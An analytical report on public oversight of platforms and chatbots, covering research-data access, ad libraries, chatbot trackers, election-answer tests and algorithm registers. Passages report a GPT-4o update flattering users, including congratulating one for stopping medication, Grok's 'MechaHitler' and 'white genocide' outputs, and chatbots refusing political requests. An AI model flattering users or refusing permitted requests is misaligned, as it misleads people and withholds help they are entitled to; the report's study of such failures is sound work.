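Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Dozens of nonprofits and newsrooms had asked it to wait until January 2025. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, argued that the tool did not show "remotely what is going on on Facebook". Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, replied that Facebook's own staff had trained academics to use it. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* quotes both.

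The replacement, the Meta Content Library, provides what Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) calls "high-quality data" and includes privacy and security protections that CrowdTangle lacked. But Engadget reported that only several hundred researchers had access to it, while tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle. Journalists could apply only if they worked for a nonprofit newsroom or with a research institution.

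The Canadian observatory had used CrowdTangle to collect posts from Facebook and Instagram. Pehlivan and colleagues could not connect the new library to their system, because users have to analyse the data inside Meta's secure environment. They wrote their own collection software for Instagram, but found Facebook harder and paused collection there. At the time, 86.5% of the politicians on their list had Facebook accounts, more than on any other platform.

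### Political ads

An ad library is a searchable public archive of ads that usually lists who paid for each one and roughly how many people saw it. Facebook and Google opened libraries of American political ads in 2018. The DSA now requires very large platforms to keep every ad shown in the EU in a library, along with the main criteria used to target it, for a year after it last appears.

These libraries are probably the most detailed public records of paid political influence online, but they depend on someone recognising an ad as political. Advertisers are supposed to declare political ads, and platforms look for undeclared ones, but scammers have little reason to declare theirs. During Canada's 2025 federal election, the Canadian network found AI-generated ads that imitated the broadcasters CBC and CTV and used divisive political content to lure people into cryptocurrency scams.

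Ad libraries also omit paid political influence that doesn't take the form of ads. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two Russians with secretly funding Tenet Media, a company that paid political influencers. According to the Media Ecosystem Observatory, the company allegedly received nearly $10 million from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and its more than 2,000 YouTube videos gained over 16 million views.

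Volunteer panels can fill some of these gaps by recording ads as people receive them. When Facebook lifted its ban on political ads before the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 2021, the change was visible in the feeds of Citizen Browser's panel, as The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* notes. New York University researchers ran a similar project using a browser extension that copied the political ads volunteers saw. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the extension broke its rules and endangered privacy.

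New EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025. They require clear labels on political ads and limit how advertisers can target them. Meta and Google complained of legal uncertainty and stopped accepting political ads in the EU.

This made their libraries less useful for monitoring politics. The platforms no longer add new entries to a category of permitted political ads, so a researcher has to search all ads for political ones that slipped through. Researchers couldn't tell from an empty political section whether parties had stopped advertising or had begun to disguise their ads as something else.

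### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers information already public on a platform, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers at universities and nonprofit organisations can ask the platform for it directly, and should get it in real time where technically possible. CrowdTangle inspired this rule, which became known as "the Crowdtangle provision", according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*. Meta closed CrowdTangle six months after the DSA came fully into force.

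The second route covers data that platforms do not publish, which could include records of what their algorithms recommended. Detailed rules for it took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results for free. The regulator decides whether to require the platform to share the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

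Researchers could use this route to calculate amplification ratios from a platform's own records, without recruiting thousands of volunteers. But it is designed for individual studies of risks to society. A regulator has to approve each request, which makes it a poor way to run a daily or weekly display.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three violations was the design of X's blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy and which could mislead users about whether an account was genuine. The other two made it harder for outsiders to monitor the platform. X's ad library was slow to use and left out basic information, including the content of ads and who had paid for them. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting it with their own software.

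The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its ad library and data access. X instead challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026. The case also matters for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission's preliminary findings against them concern researchers' access to public data too.

### What keeps an observatory running

An observatory can lose its funding as well as its access. According to a briefing note published by the Foreign Interference Commission, the Canadian network began with C$5.5 million from the federal government, which the responsible minister announced in June 2023. In April 2026, National Post's *Feds to restructure fund for combating disinformation* reported that the government was restructuring the fund that supported the network. The department would distribute the money set aside for 2026–27 only to projects it had already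 approved.

Later that month, the government confirmed C$4.3 million for the programme in 2027–28 and C$4.0 million in 2028–29, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026). These totals cover the whole programme, so they do not show how much the network will receive. A monthly dashboard needs steady funding more than most research does, because a year's gap would leave readers with no comparison for the months that follow.

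American researchers face similar uncertainty, because one funder can change the prospects of a whole field at once. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation and disinformation, according to a Nieman Lab report cited in *Data Constraints and the Future of Political Communication Research*. The National Internet Observatory, which depends on the same agency, survived the cuts.

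The observatory could depend less on governments by charging readers or taking money from platforms, but a paywall would exclude much of the public and platform money would compromise its independence. Several funders with fixed, overlapping grants would be safer, because no single funder could then close the project by withdrawing.

Researchers can also face legal and political attacks. Musk's company sued two small nonprofits over research he disliked, as Engadget notes. Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small organisation more than the research did. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about elections, came under growing political and legal pressure before the 2024 US election, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Scientists around the world call to protect research*. In December 2025 the US government barred five Europeans from the country, including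 leaders of organisations that study online hate and disinformation, and accused them of promoting censorship.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory describes much of its work as "unpermissioned research", meaning it collects public content without asking platforms first. It publishes its methods and tries to limit the personal data it gathers. In the EU, the decision against X supports researchers who meet the DSA's conditions and collect public data this way. The DSA does not give the Canadian observatory the same right to study Canadians' feeds.

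## How can the public check chatbots?

Researchers who monitor social media can collect the posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and usually only the person who asked sees it. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, give four reasons why chatbots are hard to monitor. First, their answers vary from one moment to the next, partly by chance and partly because companies adjust the models, sometimes without announcing it. Second, many answers disappear when the user closes the page, so nobody can find out what a chatbot would have told voters last month. Third, the model is part of a larger product whose filters, search tools and hidden instructions also affect what people read. Fourth, chatbots increasingly remember their users and tailor answers to them.

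Two neighbours could ask the same chatbot about the same election and get different answers without knowing it. In a March 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally.

### How a tracker works

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking the questions themselves. They write a fixed set of questions, put them to each chatbot on a schedule and score the answers by a written rule. They also save the full answers with the date and the model version, so others can check the scoring.

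Trackers need to ask each question many times, because one answer may be a fluke. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests 15 to 25 repeats. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline one time in five. A tracker that asks once has a 20% chance of catching the error, while one that asks 20 times has a 99% chance. Even with 20 repeats, the margin of error for that question's error rate would be about 18 percentage points either way, so trackers usually report averages over many questions.

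A tracker can show that answers changed, but rarely why. Fortune (2025) reported that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate in the 2024 US election, chatbots became less likely to link him with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The news had also changed, so the companies may not have altered their chatbots.

A single test cannot show whether chatbots are changing. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published a test of ten models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments. Readers would need results from the same test in an earlier month to know whether this was getting worse.

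### Three public trackers

TrackingAI, a website that the writer and television producer Maxim Lott created with his own money, follows chatbots' answers to the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. For each statement, a chatbot must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The answers give the chatbot one score from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian, and visitors can follow both scores over time.

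The scores depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rephrasing the prompt shifted the results significantly, as did further training, even on politically neutral text. Kamal and colleagues doubt that the quiz validly measures a model's bias, since people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Lott himself cautions that a position on the chart does not fully measure a chatbot's political behaviour.

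Refusals cause another problem. If a chatbot declines a question ten times, TrackingAI scores the most recent answer it did give, according to Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This could matter a great deal for some products. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer when researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. If a company made its chatbot refuse every political question, the chatbot's position on the chart would barely move. TrackingAI does label the old answers and count the refusals, so a careful reader could notice.

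SpeechMap, which volunteers run on donations, tracks chatbots' refusals. It sends models requests for help with controversial speech, such as criticism of a government. Another AI model judges whether each response is complete, evasive or a refusal, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*. SpeechMap combines the scores of each company's models into an index, a six-month moving average that gives recent releases the most weight. When the index was introduced, xAI ranked first of 19 companies, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

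The averaging makes the index slow to reflect a worse model. Under the usual formula for a six-month average, if a company with an index of 95 released a model that scored 78, the index would fall only to about 90 that month. Every refusal also lowers a company's score, even when refusing was sensible. SpeechMap's developer says 100% was never meant to be the goal, but people who read only the leaderboard may assume it is.

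*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the third tracker, AI Watchman. It asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and publishes the share each model refuses. In the first results, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. Because the passages are encyclopedic, a refusal probably reflects a passage's subject more than its tone.

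AI Watchman detected unannounced changes in chatbots. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel. In September, GPT-5 started refusing content about medication abortion while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject, but its refusals returned to normal a week later. Dai and colleagues treat these jumps as leads for journalists, not proof of a policy. That caution is justified because the site groups its topics into 52 categories. With a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm in each category, every round of testing would produce an average of two or three false alarms per model.

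| Tracker | What it asks | How it scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackingAI | Agree or disagree with quiz statements | Position on two political scales | Reuses old answers after refusals |
| SpeechMap | Help with controversial speech | An AI judge sorts responses into complete, evasive or refused | Counts sensible refusals as failures |
| AI Watchman | Repeat a Wikipedia passage | Share of passages refused | Few people use chatbots this way |

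Cost limits all such projects. AI Watchman's collection contains 3,121 passages, so sending each one 20 times would take more than 62,000 requests per model each time the test ran.

### One test, four results

*The Washington Post* tested political slant differently, by checking whether chatbots presented arguments from the left, the right or both. It found that GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. The essay's author got similar results under the *Post*'s conditions, which included a 30-word limit, and then removed the conditions step by step.

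| Conditions | Left-leaning arguments only, GPT-5.5 | Left-leaning arguments only, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

A chatbot limited to 30 words will often leave out one side. Even the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to affect the answer, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for a position, though the effect was within the margin of error.

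GPT-5.5 may still be biased. Under a stricter scoring rule, 72.6% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% for Claude. AI models did most of this scoring, and the author checked samples by hand. Readers can learn little from a figure such as "80% left-leaning" unless they also know the instructions, the questions and the scoring rule. A tracker that keeps all three fixed can still show whether a chatbot's answers have changed, even if its scores are open to dispute.

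### Voting questions in autumn 2026

Answers about voting procedures are easier to score than political slant because the registration deadline a chatbot gives is either right or wrong. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording resembled what people type.

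Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of AI products' answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of all the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The products failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

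ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. Without them the figure is 12%, close to the other test's 13.9%, although the two tests used different questions. Some errors were basic, such as Meta's Muse Spark twice giving the election date as 4 November, a day late.

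#### Which Claude?

Anthropic disputed how the nonprofit had tested Claude. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that part of the test had used the developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft, in its response about Copilot, said it had improved the product's election answers and did not raise Anthropic's objection.

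The same argument had come up two years earlier, after about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces in January 2024 and rated half of the answers inaccurate. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" for that reason.

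The objection has some merit. Voters use a product that may search the web, apply filters and follow the company's instructions, while a developer interface may do none of this unless the programmer sets it up. Their error rates can differ so much that an average is useless. If a chatbot were wrong 50% of the time through the developer interface and 10% of the time in the web version, an even mix would give 30%, a rate that no user would experience.

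But the objection does not show that Claude's web version was accurate. The nonprofit could settle much of the dispute by publishing the answers and a separate error rate for each interface. Anthropic could also publish its own error rate. In its election update, Anthropic reported that two Claude models had searched the web for 92% and 95% of a set of questions about the midterms, and concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". Those figures don't measure how often the models then answered correctly.

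A public tracker should test the app or website that people use, from an ordinary account. This is slower and more expensive than using a developer interface, and companies may forbid automated use. A cheaper option would be to run the full test through the developer interface and repeat a sample of it on the website to check whether the results still match.

#### A fake pollster

The voting project also showed why it helps to save answers. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how the nonprofit, which had been recording chatbots' answers for months, found the fake pollster in answers about 15 races. A researcher who started asking chatbots only after the admission would have had no record of what voters had been told.

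### The drift study of 2023

A tracker can test the right product and still mislead people if its questions are badly chosen. The best-known example is a study that seemed to confirm the popular suspicion that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

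All 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out within days, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried composite numbers, which are not prime, and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, that change of habit looks like a total loss of ability:

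| What the model always answers | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| "Prime" | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" | 0% | 50% |

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% by the June version. That version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as a model that gives the same answer every time.

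The revised figures still show a real change, but a different one. Chen and colleagues had told the model to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so neither was much better than guessing. With it, the March version scored 84.0%, while the June version did not follow the instruction and scored no better. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. It had mostly stopped showing its work, which a company can fix more easily than a loss of mathematical ability. Over the same three months, the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

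A voting tracker could have the same flaw. If it tested chatbots with "Can I still register?" only in states where registration was open, a chatbot that always answered yes would get a perfect score. After the deadlines passed, the same answer would be wrong every time.

### Flattery that the tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot much more flattering. OpenAI's own measures had not revealed the problem, but users soon noticed it and shared screenshots in which the chatbot praised bad business ideas and congratulated a user for stopping medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

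OpenAI explained what had happened in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a chatbot for agreeing with people.

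If OpenAI had published those test results on a dashboard, they would have looked good in the week that ChatGPT got worse. Users caught the problem because anyone could see it in a single conversation. They would have been much less likely to notice a slight bias towards one party, which would show up only across thousands of answers. Trackers are better suited to finding that kind of fault, if somebody has thought to measure it.

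### Grok's published instructions

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts so the public could review every change.

Publishing Grok's prompt soon proved partly useful. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Reporters found that xAI had just added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that it then removed the line. But xAI blamed other instructions, in old code that ran separately from the language model. People who read only the published prompt could not have known about those instructions.

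System prompts can change a chatbot's behaviour. After SpeechMap reported a poor score for one version of Grok 4 Fast, xAI rewrote the prompt and the score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%. But nobody can reliably predict the effect of a prompt by reading it. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how *The New York Times* put questions from a political survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. A published prompt is most useful alongside a tracker of the chatbot's answers, because researchers can then check whether the answers changed when the prompt did.

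### What the companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish test results when they release major models, in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect some of these results on web pages. The companies choose the tests, and most updates follow the release of new models, so a change between releases can go unreported.

AI companies define political fairness differently. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" and OpenAI for "objectivity". Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024 and has more recently tended to present both sides. Fairness scores from different companies therefore can't be compared. However, Anthropic has released its test as open-source software, so outsiders can run it on any model.

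OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) shows how much a company's measurement of bias depends on its own choices. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It then had one of its own models grade the answers against its own rules for objectivity. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models. OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search, which people are likely to need for current political questions.

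OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. But most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 5,000 dealt with a contested political question and half of those were biased, the overall figure would be only 0.01%. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful to readers.

Some company reports cover misuse instead. In September 2026 Anthropic described threats it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, call such reports valuable but want companies to publish comparable information on a regular schedule. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has proposed its own disclosure recommendations. Its *2026 Transparency Report on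 Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information privately, which does little for the public.

### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. They check 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the wages it pays for data work. The average score in the first edition was 37 out of 100 (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. xAI publishes its chatbot's instructions but discloses little else.

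Metaxa and Engler cite the fall in the average as a meaningful decline in transparency, but part of the fall has other causes. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), its researchers replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45. That is still well below the earlier 58, but the stricter indicators make it hard to tell how much less the companies were disclosing.

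Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The reports covered models including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which the companies have since replaced.

The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose, but it does not measure how their chatbots behave. A company could score highly by fully documenting its training data and safety tests even if its chatbot gave voters the wrong deadline.

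## Who reads these dashboards, and what do they conclude?

Algorithm registers seem to reach very few people. Two Dutch members of parliament, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Azarkan, asked how often people consulted the national register. Van Huffelen, the junior minister responsible, replied that it had attracted just over 10,000 visitors since it opened in December 2022, an average of 400 a week (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). That weekly average is equivalent to about one in 45,000 Dutch residents. By comparison, more than half of the Americans in YouGov's poll said they checked the weather forecast at least once a day.

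The Dutch figure leaves out separate registers such as UWV's and Amsterdam's, and it is more than three years old. The national register had 123 entries then and 1,450 by June 2026, so it may draw more readers now. The monthly counts in Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) cover participating organisations and published entries but not visitors, so they can't show whether readership has grown.

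Most Dutch people have never heard of the register. KPMG's survey *Algoritme Vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) found that 15% had heard of it in 2024, up from 9% in 2023, according to the technology news site Computable.

The Government Digital Service, which runs the British standard, lists on its public roadmap an evaluation completed in March 2026. The evaluation analysed published records to determine how well they increase people's understanding of government algorithms and their trust in them. The roadmap gives no findings and doesn't mention showing the records to members of the public, which would be the most direct way to learn whether they understood them.

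### What people want from a register

In spring 2021, before the UK launched its standard, the research firm BritainThinks spent about a month asking 32 members of the public about algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment, using online tasks and video discussions (*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, 2021). At the start, almost none of them knew that the public sector used algorithms, though a few remembered the one that helped set school exam grades in 2020.

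By the end, participants said they understood the subject fairly well, but most still did not expect to look up such information unless they had a problem. Yet they wanted the government to publish every category of information, for citizens as well as experts. One woman over 65 wrote that she would not be particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but that "the fullest information must be readily available" to anyone who felt unfairly treated. Participants also expected journalists and researchers to examine the records on their behalf and raise any concerns.

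These views are compatible, since people can value being able to look something up without expecting to do it. But the participants were paid volunteers whom BritainThinks chose for their variety, so the study cannot show how many Britons would agree.

The participants sorted the information into two tiers. The first was a short notice for people affected by an algorithm, explaining what it does, why the organisation uses it and how to ask a question. The second was a full record online. The British template kept the two tiers but puts both in the online record. BritainThinks had warned that publication alone was unlikely to increase public knowledge or trust much, because few people would look for the information. It expected signs, letters and local announcements to do more.

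The Dutch government also asked readers about its register, though most of them were professionals. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a government IT organisation interviewed 50 people in 43 sessions, only four of which were with ordinary citizens. ICTU writes in its summary that most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable. Its own table of answers is less flattering:

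| Opinion | Respondents out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The goals and audiences are unclear, and the register does not succeed at any of its possible goals | 31 |
| The texts are hard to read and full of jargon | 28 |
| The register is not yet much use to me as a citizen | 28 |
| The register is a good initiative | 27 |

Many respondents could not find the list of all algorithms without the interviewer's help. A search for "parkeren", Dutch for "to park", returned nothing, while "parkeer" returned results. ICTU carried out the interviews about six months after the launch, and the ministry had already begun improving the site when the findings came out. Better search would not meet every request, since eight people wanted any letter containing a government decision to name the algorithm that had contributed to the decision. This is close to the first tier that the British participants designed.

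### Knowing when to look

If people consult a register only when they have a problem, they must first suspect that an algorithm was involved, and often they don't. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a survey of 1,480 residents for the Dutch data protection authority. Respondents judged how likely it was that algorithms processing personal data were responsible for what happened in short scenarios. When someone shopped online for party supplies and then saw advertisements for them, 87% thought this probable, but only 36% did when someone had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing.

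The housing scenario came from a real case. A man named Jason asked for the data held about him and discovered that software had excluded him from viewings because his income had been miscalculated. He could have learned from a register entry that such software existed, but he would have needed a reason to search for it.

The survey also found that 19% of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these, 39% had not complained to anyone, often because they did not know that they could or where to do it. Some of these decisions may have been made entirely by people, because although PPC Land calls them automated, the question it describes did not mention automation. The respondents belonged to a citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited took part. People interested in public affairs are probably overrepresented, so the general public is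 probably even less likely to suspect an algorithm than the respondents were.

A letter that names the algorithm would help here, since it reaches people when they have a reason to care. It would not have helped Jason, because the software's mistake was never inviting him to anything.

### COVID-19 dashboards

Public dashboards can attract a mass audience. During the pandemic, millions of people checked COVID-19 figures every day. The figures were fresh, many covered the reader's own region, and they mattered for choices such as whether to visit an elderly relative. In many places, readers could also use them to guess whether the government was about to tighten restrictions. An algorithm register gives people few such reasons to check it. Its entries can stay the same for months, and most describe systems that the reader may never encounter.

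Although COVID-19 dashboards had a large audience, few were judged good guides to action. For *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (2021), Ivanković and colleagues assessed 158 dashboards from 53 countries in July 2020. A panel of experts scored how well each could support decisions and judged only 20 highly actionable. Those 20 tended to report local data, break it down by population group and link trends over time to policy measures. Only about a fifth of all the dashboards had text explaining the quality and meaning of the data.

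That explanation mattered because the number of reported cases depended on the number of tests. If a city halved its testing, its curve could fall while infections rose, and readers would have wrongly concluded that infections were falling. However, the review relies on experts' judgements and does not measure what readers did. Some people may have changed their plans after looking at one of the other 138 dashboards.

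The audience also depended on an emergency. Johns Hopkins University, which ran one of the best-known world maps, stopped collecting data in March 2023, when many governments were reporting less often. A dashboard of algorithmic influence might likewise attract many readers before an election or after a scandal and few in between.

### Trust without information

A display can also affect people who learn nothing from it. In *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003), the communication researcher Joseph Turow found that 57% of US adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their personal information with other companies. They took the existence of a policy to mean that it protected their information, even though a policy may say that the site shares everything.

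Something similar may happen with registers. Computable reports that after KPMG's interviewers explained the Dutch register, most respondents said it increased their trust in algorithms. In December of the same year, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) estimated that the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms with a significant impact on people. Respondents who had just learned of the register were unlikely to know how incomplete it was. Still, they were answering a direct question about trust, and people may say that openness reassures them without behaving any differently. The survey also had no comparison group.

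*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register, raises the same concern about false reassurance as Cath and Jansen. Experiments are needed to test whether the public is actually misled.

#### Explanations

Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to use a prototype nutrition-advice app. One group received no explanation for the advice, another received a real one, and a third received a "placebic" explanation, which was phrased as a reason but contained no information. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, so it is better evidence that empty explanations can gain people's trust than that they often do.

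A more realistic test was based on the Dutch police's online tool, which assesses reports of internet fraud, such as fake web shops, and recommends whether to file an official report. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version and tested it in two experiments. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of the work, reports 1,722 participants in total. Everyone received the same recommendation, but the explanation that followed varied. Participants then decided whether to file a report.

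Explanations of any form increased trust and related behaviour. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. But according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect, while information about how the algorithm reached it had only a small one.

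Because everyone received the same recommendation, the experiments could not show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants a wrong recommendation and see whether the explanation made them less willing to follow it. If trust rose equally for right and wrong recommendations, the explanation would be reassuring people without helping them judge the advice.

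*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* distinguishes making an algorithm accessible from explaining its decisions, two things governments tend to group together as transparency. It used two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation affected trust more than access did, but the effects were not consistent across the scenarios. Because a register mainly provides access, this result suggests that publishing an entry may reassure people less than either critics fear or ministers hope.

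#### Control and labels

Misplaced trust does most harm when it makes people less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied this in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). In one experiment, they invited students to create profiles for a new campus website, telling some that every profile would be published and others that a random half would be. The second group disclosed less, even though their profiles were less likely to be published. In another experiment, people who had explicit control over whether their answers were published revealed more about sensitive matters. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that people focus on their control over publication and pay too little attention to what others can do with the information afterwards.

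A platform could produce the same effect by pairing a dashboard with a page of settings. Users might feel in charge of their feeds and scroll with less suspicion, even if the settings changed very little of what they saw. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were about personal disclosures, not news feeds.

Disclosure does not always change people's trust, however. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly all participants in the labelled groups believed the label, but it had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded them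 or how accurate they thought it was. A dashboard could fail in the same way if readers understand its figures but don't change their behaviour.

### Reading on other people's behalf

Supporters of registers reasonably reply that, despite the low visitor numbers, a few readers may be enough if they are the right ones. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data argues in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that civil society organisations can use the British records to understand where the government uses algorithms and then tell the public.

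The public seems comfortable with this division of labour. In KPMG's *AI Vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), which surveyed only people familiar with AI, 80% of respondents thought AI needed oversight, and 71% of those, or about 57% of the whole sample, wanted regulators to provide it. KPMG sells audits, so it has an interest in the subject. The Dutch interior ministry wrote in a letter to parliament that the register was mainly for citizens but increasingly served governments, supervisors and researchers (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

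Some of these specialists are already at work. Open State Foundation gave the public an estimate of how much was missing, which no single entry could show. In the UK, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) examined recent disclosures about how the benefits department's fraud detection tool works and what it saves. Such a report can inform thousands of people who would never open an official record.

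But specialists don't have the time or money to read everything, and a journalist has good reason to choose a benefits algorithm that is already controversial over an unknown one. Jason's housing software could have gone unexamined for years. The public also has to hear about the findings and believe them.

#### What the specialists lack

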